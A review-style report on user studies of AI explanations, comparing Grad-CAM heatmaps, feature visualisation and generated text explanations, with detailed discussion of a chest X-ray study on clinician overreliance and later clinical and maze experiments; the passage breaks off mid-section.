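# Textual and graphical explanations of AI outputs: user tests and whether their results carry over between techniques

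## What the explanations show and how they are tested on users

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. This is difficult with machine learning. For example, a neural network trained on thousands of chest X-rays may label a new one "pneumonia", but even its builders cannot read the reasons for that label from its parameters. An explanation accompanies the label with information relevant to those reasons, such as the same X-ray with some regions coloured, a sentence about a shadow in the left lung, a chart, or a few similar X-rays. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call explanations of a single decision local and explanations of the whole model global.

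User studies have produced mixed results on whether explanations help the people who read them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of such studies that found inconsistent results on trust, usability, understanding and task performance. This is probably partly because studies differ in what the explanations contain, what they look like, and what the researchers count as success.

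### Technique and format

An explanation technique is the method that computes an explanation's content, and the explanation format is the form in which the user receives it.

A feature attribution technique, such as SHAP, gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. For a tool that estimates a person's cancer risk, the numbers might be +12 for age, +5 for smoking and −3 for exercise. A designer can draw those numbers as bars, use them to colour the rows of a table, or write "Age raised the estimate most, then smoking." The technique is the same in each case, but the sentence gives no numbers and leaves out exercise. Even changing only the format needs care, because it can also change the content.

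Different techniques can also present their explanations in the same format. Many produce a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which overlays the input with colours that show feature attributions. Two heatmaps of the same X-ray can look much alike but come from different calculations.

Neighbouring fields have long distinguished the content of explanations from their presentation. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) treats the two separately and finds that text is the most common presentation. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask designers to decide what needs explaining before deciding how to deliver it.

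Most experiments change technique and format together. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed doctors and medical students chest X-rays with a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Grad-CAM computed the heatmaps, and a text generator trained on radiology reports wrote the explanations. If clinicians do worse with the text than with the heatmaps, the cause could be the written format or what this generator wrote, and comparing those two conditions can't show which. Researchers can separate the effects of format and content by holding one of them fixed. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) does this with pairwise comparisons for content, format and their interaction. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compares visual explanations, rules and plain language with one another and with no explanation.

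The effect of format can depend on whether the explanation is accurate. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), workers rated a search assistant's answers, which came with textual or visual explanations. Presentation was not the main issue overall, but workers found the answers more useful with visual explanations when the explanations were accurate, and with textual ones when they were noisy.

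### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of the same name for convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind for image recognition. Such a network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In the later layers, the patterns are things like parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are meaningful and its feature maps still record where they occur.

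Write $y^c$ for the network's score for class $c$, and $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$, column $j$ of feature map $k$. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score would rise if that one number rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map gives the map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

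Grad-CAM then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces every negative number in the total with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A toy network with two feature maps of four cells each is enough to follow this. The class is "cat".

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

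Suppose the gradients over the first map are 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. Their average is 0.5. Over the second map they are −0.8, −0.2, −0.6 and −0.4, with an average of −0.5, so this filter's pattern counts against "cat". The weighted sum and its positive part are:

$$0.5A^1-0.5A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Stretched over the photograph, the resulting map is bright in the top-left quarter, faint in the bottom left and blank on the right. The bottom right is blank because neither filter responded there, and the top right because it held evidence against "cat", perhaps a dog, which was removed. Selvaraju and colleagues kept only the positive part because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and because maps that included them sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located it less well. This makes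 sense for finding the cat, but users can't tell from the map whether anything counted against the label.

The map is also coarse. It has 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16 and AlexNet, the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, and 7 by 7 in the X-ray network of Kayser and colleagues. Software smooths these cells into the blobs that users see. The blobs show only location, so, as Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge, a blob over the animal leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiplied the map with the output of Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level technique, and the resulting Guided Grad-CAM pictures highlight the stripes.

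Their user tests used those combined pictures. In one, 43 online workers saw a visualisation made for one of the two objects in a photograph and were asked to name that object. They were right in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. In another, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both networks had labelled correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. These results are encouraging for 2016, but neither test included plain Grad-CAM, which produces a different picture and is the version used in the chest X-ray study.

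### Feature visualisation

Grad-CAM starts from an image that somebody wants classified. Feature visualisation starts from a unit inside the network, such as one neuron or one whole feature map, and synthesises an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. If $a(I)$ is the unit's activation on image $I$, the technique looks for

$$I^* = \arg\max_I\; a(I) - \lambda R(I)$$

where $R(I)$ is a penalty on unnatural images (the regularisation) and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The procedure begins with random noise or a blank picture. It computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the objective, nudges all the pixels in the direction of improvement, and repeats this many times while the network's own weights stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives the formula for the score of an output class rather than a hidden unit, with $R(I)=\lVert I\rVert_2^2$, the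 sum of the squared pixel values.

The penalty determines much of what the user sees. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows on the image network GoogLeNet that optimising without one produces noise and nonsensical fine patterns that excite the unit strongly but do not occur in real photographs. The squared-norm penalty penalises large pixel values, and Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells (2022), in *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation*, credit it with keeping extreme pixels from dominating the picture. It ignores how the pixels are arranged, however, so speckle can remain. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image slightly at every step, removes speckle but also weakens genuine edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little before each step leaves only patterns that are robust to such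 changes. Using a second network that has learned what photographs look like as the constraint gives the most realistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the constraint.

A single picture can also mislead about what a unit responds to. For one GoogLeNet unit, plain optimisation produces a picture that looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When *Feature Visualization* added a term that pushes several pictures to differ from one another, some came out without eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. Another unit responds to cats, foxes and cars.

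The synthesised picture is a global explanation, so it is the same whatever the input was. To augment a particular output with it, somebody has to choose which units' pictures belong next to that input. Grad-CAM doesn't require this step.

### Natural-language explanations

A natural-language explanation is free text, usually generated by a model, that gives reasons for an output. Developers either train a model to write these reasons or prompt one that can already write.

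The model of Kayser and colleagues illustrates the training route. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a grid of features, from which a classifier predicts a finding, such as pneumonia. A text decoder then receives the grid and the predicted finding, and writes a sentence about that finding. The decoder was trained on sentences from radiology reports written in routine care, which link a finding to evidence in the scan, with details of location, size, severity and certainty.

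So the decoder has learned to write what a radiologist would write about such an image, given such a finding. When the classifier wrongly picks pneumonia, the decoder still has to describe the evidence for pneumonia. Training also never compares the decoder's sentence with the calculation that led to the label. The decoder and classifier share an encoder, so the text draws on the same features as the label, but that doesn't mean it reports how the classifier used them.

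Prompting means asking a large language model for an answer together with its reasons. When the reasons come before the answer, this is usually called chain-of-thought, an idea that Kayser and colleagues trace to work from 2018 on models that explain and then predict. In that order the answer can depend on the reasons, because the model generates each word from the words before it. But it may not, and readers can't tell from a fluent explanation whether it does. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes introspective explanations, which concern a model's internal logic, from justifications, which aim to make a prediction intelligible to people. Readers can easily mistake a generated justification for an introspective explanation.

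Textual explanations also have a tone. In the X-ray explanations, the mix of assertive and hedged wording comes from the reports they are based on, and Kayser and colleagues consider this tone an integral part of the explanation. Heatmaps have no equivalent of hedges such as "likely" or "consistent with".

### Faithfulness and explanation correctness

People often confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its correctness. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Explanation correctness is how much of its factual content is true, whether or not the AI's output is right.

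Suppose a classifier outputs "pneumonia" based on a small marker that portable X-ray machines leave in the corner of the image, a shortcut it learned because sicker patients more often get portable X-rays. The patient in this case does have pneumonia, in the lower left lung. A sentence pointing to an opacity in the lower left lung is correct about the disease but unfaithful to the classifier, which relied on the marker. A heatmap highlighting the marker is faithful, but a radiologist would rate it as wrong about the disease. The sentence is more useful to the doctor treating the patient, while the engineer deciding whether to release the classifier needs the heatmap.

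Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate explanation correctness from 1 to 7 for every case. Their study distinguishes correctness from both faithfulness and plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation). *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" to mean what this report calls faithfulness, so its findings are about faithfulness. No readable explanation is fully faithful because, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, a fully faithful one would describe the entire model.

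### What user tests measure

Users' opinions are the easiest thing to measure. Participants say which explanation they prefer, or rate statements such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5. Their answers help show whether people will want to use a system, but are weak evidence that they understand it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an experiment in which people overrated their own understanding after receiving inadequate explanations of single decisions, especially if they had no expertise in the subject.

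Comprehension tests use questions with right answers instead of ratings. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes understanding the explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. This distinction is useful because someone can read a bar chart correctly and still be unable to predict what the model would do with the next patient.

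In forward simulation, people use explanations to predict what a model will do. Researchers hide the model's output so that participants can't copy it. Baer and colleagues tested 200 participants this way. Each saw wavy curves overlaid with a heatmap and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign each curve to class A or class B. A peak at one particular place meant A, and a valley there meant B. The rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys, so only the heatmap could show where to look. Participants completed 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The researchers shifted the heatmaps so that, depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch covered the place that mattered.

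Test accuracy in the four groups was 69%, 63%, 54% and 53%, with chance at 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Many participants stayed near chance even with perfectly placed heatmaps.

The same participants also answered questions. Only 14 of the 51 with perfect heatmaps could describe the rule, and some participants predicted the AI well while describing the wrong pattern. Self-ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group with perfect heatmaps. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that self-ratings are less useful as a measure when explanations are worse, and in practice nobody tells users when an explanation is worse.

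The last kind of measure is how accurate people's decisions are when they use the AI. Participants see the output and the explanation and make a decision, which the researchers check against the truth. The researchers need to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because an explanation can simply make people agree with the AI more often. This raises accuracy where the AI is right and lowers it where the AI is wrong. Accepting the AI's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and an average over all cases does not reveal it.

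Invented figures make the point. Users judge 100 cases, and the AI is right on 70 of them.

| | Users who prefer it | Correct decisions, AI right | Correct decisions, AI wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75 of 100 |
| Explanation A | 70% | 66 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 72 of 100 |
| Explanation B | 30% | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 78 of 100 |

Users prefer explanation A by a wide margin, and it gives the best results of the three on the cases where the AI is right. Overall it does worse than no explanation, because its readers accept 24 of the 30 wrong outputs. The overall results also depend on how often the AI is right. If it were right on 95 cases in 100 and users' acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs stayed the same, A would beat B by about 91 to 88, reversing their ranking with no change to either explanation.

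In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked online workers whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer and explained it with either four photographs of plates it categorised as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI with the ingredient lists, and they also trusted it more. When the AI was wrong, the same people decided correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. When it was right, they decided correctly 78% of the time with the photographs and 81% with the lists. Weighted by the AI's accuracy, the averages are about 74% and 73%, which almost hides the 15-point difference in the cases that matter most, when the AI is wrong.

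Buçinca and colleagues also ran a forward simulation with the same food pictures and 183 other participants. Participants scored 64% with either explanation, and 62% of them preferred the photographs. Anyone relying on that test would have predicted the wrong favourite and missed the difference in overreliance. The researchers suggest that forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a real decision can skip it and often do. They could not prove this, but they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

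Every user experiment on explanations raises three questions: what the researchers varied, what they measured, and whom they tested. The food study compared a row of photographs with a list of words, so it varied technique and format together. It measured opinion and accuracy, and its participants were adults in the United States who know food from daily life. The clinicians in the study by Kayser and colleagues were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers chose them because they know enough to doubt the AI but too little to ignore it. Dhar and colleagues would count these clinicians as operators, people with high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge, and would put patients and developers in two other groups. A coloured picture that lets a developer see that a classifier is using a marker in the corner of the image may make no sense to a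 patient.

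## Chest X-rays explained by text, by heatmap and by both

In a 2024 experiment by Kayser and colleagues, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays and decided whether to accept an AI tool's suggestion. They read 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion with no explanation, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a generated text, or with both.

### The set-up

Each case included an X-ray, some patient context and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia or pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). Participants rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". When a case included an explanation, they also rated how useful it was for judging the suggestion.

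Participants thought they were working with four different AI models, but a single classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers hoped this belief would keep people's opinion of one kind of explanation from affecting how they treated the next. Because the classifier was always the same, if one "model" seemed more accurate than another, the explanations are the likely reason. The researchers also randomised the order of the conditions, enforced three-minute breaks between them and doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants.

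The researchers used a real classifier but set its accuracy by choosing the cases. Three radiologists first annotated 160 X-rays. The researchers dropped any X-ray that one radiologist had marked "definitely present" and another "not present", then picked 80 so that the AI's suggestion was right for 56 (70%) and wrong for 24. They wanted enough errors to study without making the AI seem useless.

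The radiologists decided by majority vote whether each suggestion was right. Each pair of radiologists agreed only moderately on the 80 chosen cases, with kappa values between 0.45 and 0.50. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. All their disagreements involved a "maybe", so participants' scores depend partly on how the majority settled some unclear X-rays.

### Why the correctness ratings don't compare across formats

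The radiologists also rated how correct each explanation was. When the AI's suggestion was right, they rated how correctly the text or heatmap explained it, and when it was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to that suggestion. An explanation for a wrong suggestion can therefore still score well. For example, if the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs, but the text describes hazy patches that are visible on the X-ray and that bleeding could cause, the text is largely correct.

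A rating of 5 means something different for a text than for a heatmap, however. A heatmap only shows where the evidence is. A sentence such as "a small, dense opacity in the left lower lobe, likely pneumonia" makes claims about size, density, location and certainty, and any of them can be wrong. A text can therefore contain more correct information than a heatmap, but also more errors. The radiologists generally rated heatmaps higher, but this may only mean that heatmaps make vaguer claims, which are harder to get wrong.

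Kayser and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting each format's average from its ratings. A text with a score of +1 is one point better than the average text, but the scores don't show whether it is better or worse than a heatmap with a score of +1. The study can therefore show what happens when texts or heatmaps get better or worse, but it can't compare a text and a heatmap that are equally correct.

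### The statistical model

Each participant saw each X-ray only once, in one of the four conditions. About 21 people saw each X-ray with a heatmap, and about 21 others saw it with a text. Simple averages could therefore make a condition look better because good readers happened to see the hard X-rays in it.

To correct for this, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the chance that a particular participant decides correctly on a particular X-ray. Its fixed effects are the influences the researchers wanted to measure: whether the AI's suggestion was right, which type of explanation came with it, and how correct that explanation was. The model lets the effect of each influence depend on the others. For example, text can raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, and a better explanation can help in the first case and harm in the second. Explanation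 correctness enters the model only together with explanation type, because the correctness ratings have no common scale across types.

The random effects adjust for each participant's skill and each X-ray's difficulty. Difficulty varied much more than skill. By the model's estimates, a participant with a 75% chance of being right on an average X-ray would have about a 64% chance on one that is one standard deviation harder. A participant one standard deviation less skilled would still have about a 70% chance on the average X-ray. A study's choice of X-rays can therefore matter more than its choice of doctors, at least within a group like this one.

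The full model fitted the data significantly better than one that included only whether the suggestion was right (p = 0.005), so the explanations made some difference. The accuracy figures below are the full model's predictions, and differences between them are in percentage points.

### Text made wrong suggestions more persuasive

Over all 80 cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

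When the AI was wrong, however, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 points lower than with text and heatmap together, and 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps alone. Participants also agreed with the AI more often when it gave only a text explanation, in 67.3% of all cases against an average of 63.8% for the other types.

The extra agreement helped most clearly when the suggestion was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with both. Poor heatmaps probably made people doubt correct suggestions more often than poor texts did. This looks like overreliance that happened to improve accuracy, since the poor texts gave participants little good reason to agree.

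Kayser and colleagues suggest that the extra agreement may come from the assertive tone of the texts or from the human-like quality of language in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not vary the tone of the texts or how human-like they were.

Participants liked the texts. After the last condition they ranked the four "models":

| | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last | Seconds per X-ray |
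|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% | 43.1 |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% | 39.6 |

The combination got slightly more first places than text alone, but text had the better average rank because almost nobody ranked it last. Heatmaps ranked below no explanation on average. Participants also thought the heatmap model was on average 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two were equally accurate by design. Anyone choosing a format from these opinions would drop the heatmap, even though it did better when the AI was wrong.

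Participants took about seven seconds longer to decide with a text explanation than with none. Including a heatmap with the text added only another 0.3 seconds, which was not a significant difference. One account of overreliance is that people rely too much on AI because checking it takes too much effort. If that is right, the heatmap may have made the text easier to check by showing where to look, but this is a guess that the study did not test.

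### Right and wrong advice, good and bad explanations

To see when explanations help, Kayser and colleagues split them into a better-rated and a worse-rated half and crossed this with whether the AI was right. That gives four combinations, each with an X-ray from the study as an example:

| | Worse-rated explanation | Better-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | *Revealing.* The AI suggested atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), which was wrong. The poor explanations helped participants notice the error. | *Misleading.* The AI suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), which was wrong. The good explanations led participants to agree. |
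| **AI right** | *Confusing.* The AI correctly suggested aspiration (inhaled food or fluid). The poor explanations made participants less accurate than no explanation did. | *Convincing.* The AI correctly suggested pneumonia. Accuracy was high with the good explanations, especially the text. |

The study calls revealing and convincing explanations, which push people towards the right decision, "insightful". It calls misleading and confusing explanations "deceptive", although nobody intends to deceive and a "misleading" explanation can be almost entirely true.

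With insightful explanations, accuracy was highest for the combination of text and heatmap, at 6.3 points above no explanation, 4.5 points above heatmaps alone and 7.1 points above text alone. The model's estimate for text alone is 76.5%, which implies about 84% for the combination, 79% for heatmaps and 77% for no explanation. Text alone was therefore no better than no explanation, even when its content pointed to the right decision, but adding it to a heatmap improved accuracy.

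Deceptive explanations lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for heatmaps and by 3.9 points for heatmaps combined with text, although the second drop just misses significance (p = 0.06). Whether the explanation was insightful or deceptive made less difference for text alone, except in the misleading cases, where people given text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people given no explanation.

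Overall, participants paid more attention to the quality of heatmaps than to the quality of texts when deciding whether to believe the AI. Their usefulness ratings fit this, because when they correctly rejected a wrong suggestion, they rated worse heatmaps as more useful but did not do the same for worse texts. A heatmap that highlights a shoulder, for example, is a good reason to doubt "pneumonia".

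The 6.3-point gain from showing both formats applies only to cases with insightful explanations, which the researchers needed the radiologists' ratings to identify. A doctor can't identify these cases beforehand, because whether an explanation is insightful depends on whether the AI is right, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. Over all cases, the combination had no significant advantage, so the results don't establish that hospitals should show both formats.

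More correct explanations would help when the AI is right, but they make its errors more believable when it is wrong. Doctors need explanations that get worse when the AI is wrong. Faithful explanations might do this in some cases, since the explanation would look strange if a classifier reached "pneumonia" by using the wrong part of the image. But the study did not measure faithfulness, and its text generator wrote a sentence to fit each prediction, right or wrong.

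### How gains and losses can cancel out

Suppose an explanation format raises accuracy by 3 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 7 points when the AI is wrong (these numbers are invented). If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, the overall change in points is

$$3a-7(1-a)=10a-7$$

At an AI accuracy of 70%, the format has no net effect, because in 1,000 cases it adds 21 correct decisions among the 700 where the AI is right and removes 21 among the 300 where it is wrong. At 60% accuracy it adds 18 and removes 28, a net loss of 10 decisions, or 1 point. At 90% it adds 27 and removes 7, a net gain of 2 points. In general, a format that gains $G$ points when the AI is right and loses $L$ when it is wrong breaks even at an AI accuracy of $L/(G+L)$.

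Something similar probably happened with the X-rays. Text raised agreement with the AI by about 3.5 points overall and by 6 or 7 points where the AI was wrong, so it must have raised it by roughly 2 points where the AI was right. At 70% AI accuracy, these effects nearly cancel. The lack of an overall difference is therefore partly due to the researchers' choice of 70%. If they had chosen 90%, the same behaviour might have made text look helpful.

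Kayser writes in his doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (2025), that clinicians' overreliance on text explanations led to more diagnostic errors. This is true of the cases where the AI was wrong, but it isn't established for all 80 cases together.

The formula assumes that $G$ and $L$ stay fixed as the AI improves, and I wouldn't

 count on that. People who rarely see the AI fail may stop checking it, which would make each remaining error more costly. Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, whereas a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary follow-up scan have very different consequences for the patient.

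### How well the findings hold up

The researchers compared many pairs of conditions in many subsets of cases, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more will look significant by chance. The appendix therefore repeats the results with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold for each result depend on how many of the others have low p-values. If a study makes ten comparisons, a p-value of 0.04 stays significant only if at least eight of the ten are at 0.05 or below.

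After this correction some effects are no longer significant, but the combination still helps when the explanations are insightful. That result had p-values below 0.005 against text and against no explanation. The two differences behind the overreliance finding, 7.3 and 6.2 points, had p-values reported only as below 0.05, so they are more likely to lose significance. Kayser and colleagues registered their study in advance and argue that it should be judged by effect sizes. That's reasonable, and the overreliance finding also fits the agreement rates and the opinion data, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's phrase "severe overreliance" suggests.

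The findings about wrong suggestions also all come from just 24 X-rays, split between revealing and misleading cases. The statistical model adjusts for the difficulty of each image, but a dozen or so X-rays of each kind are a small sample of the ways a classifier can be wrong.

The participants also came mainly from the United Kingdom and Romania, and had to pass a screening with three test X-rays. Specialists may want different explanations. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about chest X-ray AI, radiologists named the heatmap and the AI's confidence level as the most essential information, and only some asked for richer explanations of why the AI reached its conclusion. A specialist who knows what pneumonia looks like may need only the location. Interviews can't show whether heatmaps would improve these radiologists'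 decisions.

The experiment also tested only one generator of text explanations. This generator was trained on a collection of over 38,000 explanations, which Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*. Rio-Torto (2026), in *WeNLEX*, argues that training on annotated explanations produces texts that are plausible but not faithful to the classifier. WeNLEX instead generates an image from each explanation and checks that the classifier represents this image much as it represents the original X-ray. It needs as few as five human-written explanations per diagnosis to keep the wording plausible. If its texts are more faithful, they might expose errors that the older generator hid, and doctors might then rely on the texts less when the AI is wrong, but only a new user test could show this.

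"Heatmap" likewise means Grad-CAM. The researchers chose it because an earlier comparison had found it the most accurate of the common heatmap techniques for medical images, and they compared it by eye with four related ones. The choice was sensible, but a technique with finer or less accurate maps could give different results. Kayser and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which visual aids improved non-specialists' X-ray diagnoses and another in which they didn't.

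Participants had to rate the explanation in every case, partly so that they would engage with it, but doctors on a busy ward can ignore explanations. The study lasted about an hour per person, so it can't show whether people learn to distrust the texts after being misled a few times.

### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly agree that clinicians like text. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, compared several kinds of explanation and strongly preferred free text. They also stressed that evidence such as similar patients is valuable for building trust.

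Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, come closest to the original comparison. They showed 33 participants, mostly physicians and some medical students, chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, written reports and bounding boxes (rectangles drawn around the suspicious area). Participants rated them from 1 to 5:

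| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Heatmaps did badly again, scoring lower than no explanation at all on three of the four questions. The bounding box did much better, although it also just marks a location, so the low opinion of heatmaps doesn't extend to visual explanations in general. Text also worked better with a box than with a heatmap. For use in practice, the report with a heatmap scored 2.88, a full point less than the report with a box and about half a point less than the report alone.

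Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses in Wagner and Schlippe's study, so their results on actual decisions seem to contradict those of Kayser and colleagues. But this evidence is weak, because participants judged only two cases with each kind of explanation, one with a right suggestion and one with a wrong one. X-rays vary a lot in difficulty, so the heatmap cases may have been harder.

The texts also differed in how likely they were to contradict the AI's diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe print an example in which the AI diagnoses atelectasis, but the text report describes a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and otherwise clear lungs. This gives a doctor an obvious reason to doubt the diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues' generator was much less likely to contradict the diagnosis. Two studies of text explanations can therefore give readers very different chances of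 catching an error.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) study how several formats of text explanation, all written by large language models, affect physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared text and visual explanations in a diabetes meal-planning task, but with only 18 people per condition. Their abstract reports significantly better decisions with text explanations, while their results section reports this for visual ones, so the study can't support either format.

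Orson Xu of Columbia University led the largest of the new studies, which concerns skin diseases and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, 623 lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, while 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students had to choose between four skin diseases. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of AI help, including a bare prediction with a confidence score, a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a text from a large language model.

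In DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), text explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with text and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. If these figures are percentage-point changes from lay people's unaided accuracy, AI help with text would improve their accuracy overall only if the AI were right more than about 61% of the time. Text also often made lay people more confident in wrong answers.

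As with the X-rays, text explanations make users agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right. But the figures only compare text explanations to no explanation, so they don't show whether heatmaps would have been safer.

Physicians were harder to persuade. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with text and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with text. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the effect of persuasive text fades sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

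That is some evidence that the X-ray result doesn't apply to all clinicians. Primary care physicians may be more familiar with rashes than Kayser and colleagues' participants were with X-rays. But the two studies also used different text generators, diseases and comparison conditions, so expertise is only one possible reason their results differ.

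## Highlights compared with written explanations

In the X-ray study, clinicians accepted more wrong suggestions with text explanations than with heatmaps. Text may be harder to check than a picture, or more convincing, and the study's results are consistent with both possibilities. Experiments with mazes and with reading questions give some evidence on each.

### When checking is worth the effort

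*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance is partly a choice. People can accept an AI's answer with no effort, or they can work to check it. On this account, they check when the benefit of checking outweighs the effort.

The paper gives no formula for this, but a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose a user believes that the AI's answer is wrong with probability $p$. A right answer is worth $B$ to the user, and checking costs $c$ and always turns a wrong answer into a right one. Then checking pays when

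$$pB>c$$

Suppose the user thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth up to 0.2 cents, so hardly anyone would bother to check.

On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why so many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one of them, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's argument took about as much effort as reading the passage.

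To test the account, the researchers used mazes because they could control the difficulty. Online workers in the United States saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Accepting every suggestion would have been sensible with a much better AI. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 cells. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

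Some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, while others saw it as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could catch the error. The two formats had the same content, which is rare in this field. But a list of directions has no argument or tone, so it has little in common with the sentences a language model writes.

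### Coloured paths and written directions

The second of the five experiments compared 170 people who saw coloured paths with 170 who saw written directions. Overreliance was lower with the coloured paths in both maze sizes that the researchers compared:

| Maze | Coloured path minus written directions | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (25 by 25) | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Hard (50 by 50) | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |

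A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.

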